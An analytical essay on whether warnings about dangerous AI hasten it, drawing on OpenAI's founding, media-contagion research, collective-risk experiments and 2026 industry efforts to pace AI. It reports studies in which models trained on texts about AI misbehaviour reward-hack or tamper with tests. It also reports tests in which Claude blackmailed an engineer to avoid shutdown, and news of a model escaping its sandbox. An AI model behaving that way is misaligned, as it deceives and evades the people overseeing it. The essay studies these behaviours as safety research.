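In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky got many people in the field interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

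Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wants governments to ban what OpenAI is building, but Altman's writing from the time supports what he said. In a February 2015 blog post about the danger of superhuman AI, he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Elon Musk had recommended the same book six months earlier and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

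In May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

The email shows how a warning can become a reason to build. Bostrom says in his book that a superintelligence could be catastrophic and that a race to build one would make this more likely, but he doesn't tell readers to start a company. Altman and Musk added their own beliefs that nobody could stop the technology and that they would handle it better than Google. Someone who accepted the warning but thought governments could stop the work might have spent the money on lobbying instead.

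Other founders have given similar reasons. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its founders had started the company because they expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution and weren't confident that it would go well. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. These people would presumably have worked on AI anyway, since most of them were already doing so. The warnings seem to have affected which companies they started and what they hoped to achieve.

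DeepMind is a more mixed case. Its co-founder Shane Legg took the danger very seriously, and he and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run. But Legg credits his early interest in human-level AI to a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was enthusiastic about intelligent machines, which suggests that optimism about a technology can draw people to it at least as well as warnings can.

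*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum post, makes larger claims, including that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay about the approach of superintelligence, probably helped cause Stargate, the data-center project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. The post cites no statement from anyone involved. The essay may have made politicians more receptive to the project, but OpenAI wanted the computing power for its own reasons.

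It is harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Google had its own AI laboratory by 2011, and Facebook opened one in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who never feared the technology. Researchers at Google invented the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. So large companies would have been building powerful AI even if nobody had called it dangerous. But OpenAI developed that design further and faster than Google did, and after it released ChatGPT in 2022, its competitors hurried to catch up. If the warnings were critical to starting OpenAI, they may well have caused today's AI to arrive a few years earlier.

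The same warnings also led to some of the work on making AI safe. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015, and many current safety researchers say they entered the field because of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. A widely heard warning can produce both a new company and its critics, though in this case the company grew much faster.

### What news coverage of suicide does

Historical cases rarely let researchers compare people who heard about an idea with people who didn't. Suicide is one of the few dangerous behaviors for which they have measured the effect of publicity, because deaths are recorded by date and news reports can be counted.

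*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies and found that suicides rose by 13% in the month or two after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports mentioned the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Reports about suicide in general had no clear effect. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, which uses data from 1947 to 2016, suggests that such reports may make a particular method come to mind more easily for a vulnerable person. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's proposal that ease of recall affects people's judgments, except that here it would affect their actions.

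Coverage can also protect people. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* reports that the first study of this "Papageno effect" found fewer suicides after news stories about people who had considered suicide and got through the crisis. Randomized trials have since suggested that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* reports that people who are already vulnerable seem to benefit most. The trials are stronger evidence of cause than the studies of news coverage, but they mostly measured suicidal thoughts, while the 13% and 30% figures are for deaths.

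These results apply best to a lone attacker with an easily available weapon, because such a person also acts without a budget or a team. If publicity increased the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe by 13%, the chance of disaster would rise by only one or two percentage points under Bostrom's reasoning about the apocalyptic residual, which treats each power of ten as about equally likely to be the number of willing people required. The 30% figure is more worrying, because it suggests that people already in danger of acting can take their method from the news. A 30% increase in the use of a common method is a limited change, but if nobody had thought of using a particular technology, going from no attackers to one could matter enormously.

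The results are much weaker evidence about companies and governments. Building a superintelligence takes thousands of people several years, so a short-lived impulse can't sustain the work, and investors and officials have time to hear the counterarguments. The protective effect may carry over a little better, since readers can copy what they read about someone who faced a terrible possibility and dealt with it. The story of the biologists who gave up mirror life could have this effect on other scientists, though nobody has tested whether it does.

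### Training AI on texts about dangerous AI

Warnings about AI may affect AI systems directly. Developers train language models on text that includes novels and research papers in which AIs deceive people or seize power. A model learns to continue text in ways that resemble its training data, so when it plays the role of an AI, it might behave like the AIs in those texts. The researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". *Consider keeping your threat models private*, another forum post, warns that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those outcomes more likely.

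Early evidence came from an Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, often games its tasks to get a high score. The documents discussed this behavior without giving examples to copy. In the largest model, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents claiming that Claude never did it lowered the rate to 3.5%. One of the smaller models showed no increase. More realistic later training removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade the model's code, but slight increases in milder gaming remained.

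Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several small models from scratch, varying only the training texts about AI. They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with one acceptable action and one harmful one. Some situations matched ones in the added texts, and others were new.

| Training text | Harmful choices on matching questions | Harmful choices on new questions |
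|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text, far more than any author could contribute. Yet those about misbehaving AI increased harmful choices by only six points on matching questions and not at all on new ones. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, so existing writing about AI seems to have some effect. But the filter removed about 9% of all documents, including neutral and favorable ones, so frightening stories may not be the whole cause.

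After the usual further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model that had been trained on the bad documents made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with some experience of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad documents only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm remained after the further training.

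They tested small models with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the work an AI agent does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with a larger model and more realistic tests. Good and bad documents shifted answers to similar multiple-choice questions as expected, but the effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason through problems. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the models trained on good and bad documents behaved about equally well overall. OpenAI left out safety training, so that can't be why the difference disappeared.

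Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training examples can easily override what a model learns from documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text describing dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, even when this costs money. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when they repeated the training with just 164 examples that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. This is evidence against relying on uplifting documents alone to make AI safe, but it also suggests that the effect of frightening documents is fragile.

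Stories play a larger role in Anthropic's account of its own model, Claude. In tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model most likely learned from science fiction to expect such behavior. The harmful behavior was more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as though the model had taken on a different character. But the researchers mainly blame gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered an AI acting on its own. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced harmful behavior in these tests to about zero.

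AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than stories, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The group has an interest in the answer because it wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI escapes human control. Tice and colleagues used a passage from it to write one of their test questions. But the experiments mostly support the group's view. The group also points out that developers can remove harmful texts from the training data, which is easier than persuading everyone on the internet to stop writing them.

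We can't infer from this whether frightening stories make people more likely to build AI. Developers can choose what a model trains on and correct it afterwards, but nobody can supply 1% of what a terrorist reads in a lifetime, or retrain an ambitious founder who has drawn the wrong lesson from a book.

### Ideas that nobody took up

Stories about warnings that backfired are memorable, and people who worry about publicity tend to collect them. Suppose writers publicize 200 dangerous ideas and people pursue ten of them. People also pursue eight of another 200 that got no publicity. Publicity would then explain about two of the ten cases. But someone who looked only at those ten would find a warning before each one, and might blame it every time.

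Many publicized ideas seem never to have been carried out. The cobalt bomb was discussed in a radio broadcast and in newspapers, and it appeared in several films, but no government is known to have built one. Mirror life has had more attention since the 2024 warning than ever before, yet some of the people closest to making it have stopped.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves until they had consumed everything on Earth, a fate people soon called "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy made the idea famous again in a Wired article in 2000, and Michael Crichton put swarms of such machines in a bestselling novel two years later. Governments spent billions on nanotechnology in the following years, but mostly on new materials and electronics. Nobody knows how to build Drexler's machines, so this is weak evidence that people would refuse to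 build them.

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, but no government is known to have tried to turn the technique into a weapon. Such a weapon would be slow, hard to aim and visible through telescopes before it hit, so a government with nuclear missiles would have little use for it.

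"Dirty bombs", which would scatter radioactive material, are a better test because they are much more feasible. They have been in the news since at least 2002, when the American government announced that it had arrested a man on suspicion of planning one. Terrorist groups have shown interest, yet none is known to have set one off. Security around radioactive material is probably part of the reason. But official warnings about dirty bombs also tend to explain that the radiation would probably kill few people. A terrorist who believes this has less reason to build one, whereas Cohen told his audience that a small bag could kill half of Washington.

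## Can rivals who fear the same disaster stop together?

Rivals can all believe a warning and still not stop, because fearing the same disaster doesn't by itself make them trust one another. Researchers have studied how groups behave in this situation by giving students small sums of money that they could lose. The leading AI companies have been in a similar situation since July 2026, with far more at stake.

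### Ten rounds to save €40

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and then saw what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, the researchers spent it on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the students kept what they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing the rest of their money. A fair share was €20 each, or €2 a round.

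| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | What a student keeps after giving a fair share, if the group succeeds | What a student who gives nothing can expect to keep, if the group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the students were right not to pay, since avoiding the loss cost more than the expected loss. At 50%, paying and not paying were about equally good. At 90%, every student would have been much better off in a group that succeeded, but half the groups failed.

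These groups did care about the danger. Students gave more when the risk was high, and the groups that failed tended to miss the target by a small margin. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls this the worst possible result, because the students had given most of the money needed and would probably lose the rest of their money too. Each student could hope that somebody else would put in the last few euros.

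Later experiments have varied the game. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Zhen Wang and colleagues let some groups exchange simple messages about how they felt and how they thought things were going. These groups kept investing even when they had fallen well behind, and succeeded more often. Groups of 11 did worse than groups of 3, with or without messages. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (2021), Aron Szekely and colleagues had people play once a day for 28 days, with new partners each time. They found that a higher risk produced stronger norms of contributing, which lasted better when the risk later changed.

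Dividing the cost is harder when the players are unequal. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones gave up a larger share of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) describes the same pattern. Rivals in a race are unequal too, because a halt leaves the leader in front, and the company or country behind may be less willing than the poorer players were to make the larger sacrifice.

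Governments also negotiate through representatives, an arrangement Milinski's team tested with 630 students in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who gave less than their share and held out until the fairer players made up nearly all the difference. This works for the voters as long as somebody on the other side gives way.

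### When nobody knows where the edge is

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people, unlike Milinski's students, don't know exactly how much they need to contribute, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest cost €1 each. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the players each proposed a group target and made a nonbinding pledge.

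If the other nine players have contributed 135 chips between them, the tenth can complete the 150 by contributing 15, which costs €6 and saves €15. Each player who trusts the others therefore has a selfish reason to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg found that fear of the threshold made cooperation "virtually assured". It made little difference if the players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

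Other groups knew that the loss would be €15, but knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Ignoring a small return that every chip earned, that reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays €1 for the chip and €1.50 to the whole group. The group should therefore contribute everything it has, but each player does better by holding back, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation collapsed, even though the players could still agree on a target.

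If the threshold lies within a range of ten chips, each chip in that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.50 to the person who pays for it. A wider range makes each chip worth less, so the selfish reason to contribute disappears once the range exceeds about 15 chips. In a follow-up published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small but almost never did when it was large.

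This is bad news for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. Researchers have argued a great deal about how bad the disaster would be, but in these experiments uncertainty about its severity did little harm, while uncertainty about how close it was did much more.

### From students to superpowers

A student who loses €40 has wasted an afternoon at worst. People would probably try harder if failure would kill them, and a government might do a great deal to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, even though students wouldn't pay €20 to avoid a 10% risk of losing their money. But the groups that narrowly failed when the risk was 90% already wanted to succeed, and a stronger motive wouldn't have settled who should pay the last few euros.

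The temptation to cheat was also much smaller in the laboratory. A student who gave nothing kept €40 and gained no power over the other five. A company that keeps developing AI while its rivals stop might take their customers, and a country might fear that the winner would have power over it. The students also accepted what the experimenter told them about the danger, whereas AI developers disagree about it and have no such authority to consult.

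In other ways, cooperation was harder for the students than it is for governments. The students were anonymous, had little time, and couldn't sign contracts or punish cheats. Governments can negotiate for years, send inspectors and impose sanctions. The games can show that fear of a shared loss isn't always enough to make people cooperate, and which changes help, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that America and China will reach an agreement.

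Role-playing exercises come closer to the real setting but offer weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play the leaders of states and AI companies. The paper reports that races made the game's world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. But the study had no comparison group, and the players may have been acting out what they had read about AI races.

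### What AI developers have said

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and has since reached 1,171. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

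The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't promise to use it. A letter like this can still be useful in a stag hunt, because it shows each company that people at the others are worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed.

By September the chief executives were saying it too. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On September 12 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within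 nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz wrote the next day in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei made three proposals. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. America would seek agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

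Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would also limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. If every company had to wait, none would fall behind its rivals by doing so. If each model takes four months to produce its successor, a 75-day wait would stretch this to about six and a half months, so two years would bring fewer than four generations of AI instead of six.

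Amodei still considers a general pause, as opposed to a slowdown, "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes people can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is very close to LeCun's principle, but the condition for stopping is hard to meet, because someone can think safe AI is possible and still expect a serious chance of disaster.

On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of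 AI.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies write to keep small ones out. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but firms making many small custom models can't. A law that covered only the most powerful models would avoid most of this problem, but it would also leave out smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which worry some safety advocates.

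Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leader benefits when everyone slows down, but this can't fully explain the support for a slowdown, since companies behind Anthropic endorsed the idea too. A company gives up very little by endorsing a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so what the companies have said so far may not show whether they are sincere.

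### What they have done alone

OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused again after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

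These pauses are decent evidence for LeCun's view that people stop when they see that something is unsafe. OpenAI had a great deal to lose and stopped anyway, without waiting for its rivals. But it stopped for only a couple of weeks at a time, to repair its own security, and then resumed. It may also have stopped late. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

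*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. If the leading companies are only about three months apart, that delay is about half of a lead, which makes it a more convincing sign of sincerity than an essay. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, the one part of Amodei's September plan that a company could carry out alone.

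VandeHei and Allen describe reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. But the companies also face financial pressure to continue. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but at the time it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

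A company that stops alone learns whether it can withstand the delay, but it learns whether its rivals would join it only if they can see the halt while it is happening and have some reason to respond. None of these delays included an offer to stop for as long as rivals did.

### What binds them

On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The companies also didn't agree to slow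 down.

The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described Trump and Congress as in no rush to act, and on December 2 VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". The best prospect for a law may be the new Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January and could push a bill through, though the White House might not welcome it, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

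America and China have agreed on even less. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

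A hotline is worth having because it could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't help a government find out whether the other side has stopped training a model.

So by early December nobody had to slow down. The attempt hasn't necessarily failed, because the letter is only four months old and arms control usually takes much longer. Nine years passed between the Castle Bravo test, which alarmed people around the world, and the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. AI developers have less time than that if Amodei's warning about the next six months is even roughly right.

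### When stopping together could work

A visible threshold would help most. Since there is no natural one, governments would have to set a limit themselves, perhaps at a certain amount of computing power or at the point where AI does most of the work of building its successor. When Barrett and Dannenberg's players missed a known threshold, they all automatically lost €15. But the first company to cross a treaty limit might lose nothing, and might gain a great deal, unless somebody penalized it. Agreement alone may not prevent this, since players facing an uncertain threshold could also agree on a target but then didn't meet it. A treaty limit therefore needs penalties large enough to deter companies as strongly as the real danger would if everyone could see it.

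Having few rivals also helps. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 53% for six developers and 4% for thirty. Today only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI, though none of the six that signed the White House accord is Chinese. More companies will likely be able to build it as the technology gets cheaper, so an agreement is probably easier to reach now than in ten years.

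Each side must then be able to check on the others quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated for two decades. Training the largest models takes enormous data centers, which are easier to find than germ laboratories, but from the outside a data center training a forbidden model may look just like one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference. Amodei's company has let them in, but it is much harder to imagine either the Chinese or the American government admitting evaluators from the other country.

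Finally, rivals have to believe one another. In real life, a rival could keep going simply because it thinks the danger is imaginary, without being one of Fudenberg and Koh's "crazy types." Inspectors can confirm what a company is doing today, but not what it believes or what it will do next year.

Rivals who don't yet trust each other could start with a short pause. Two companies might stop training for two weeks, with evaluators in both buildings, and then try a month. If one cheated in the first two weeks, it would gain a two-week lead, which the other could probably make up, and everyone would know not to trust that company in a longer pause.
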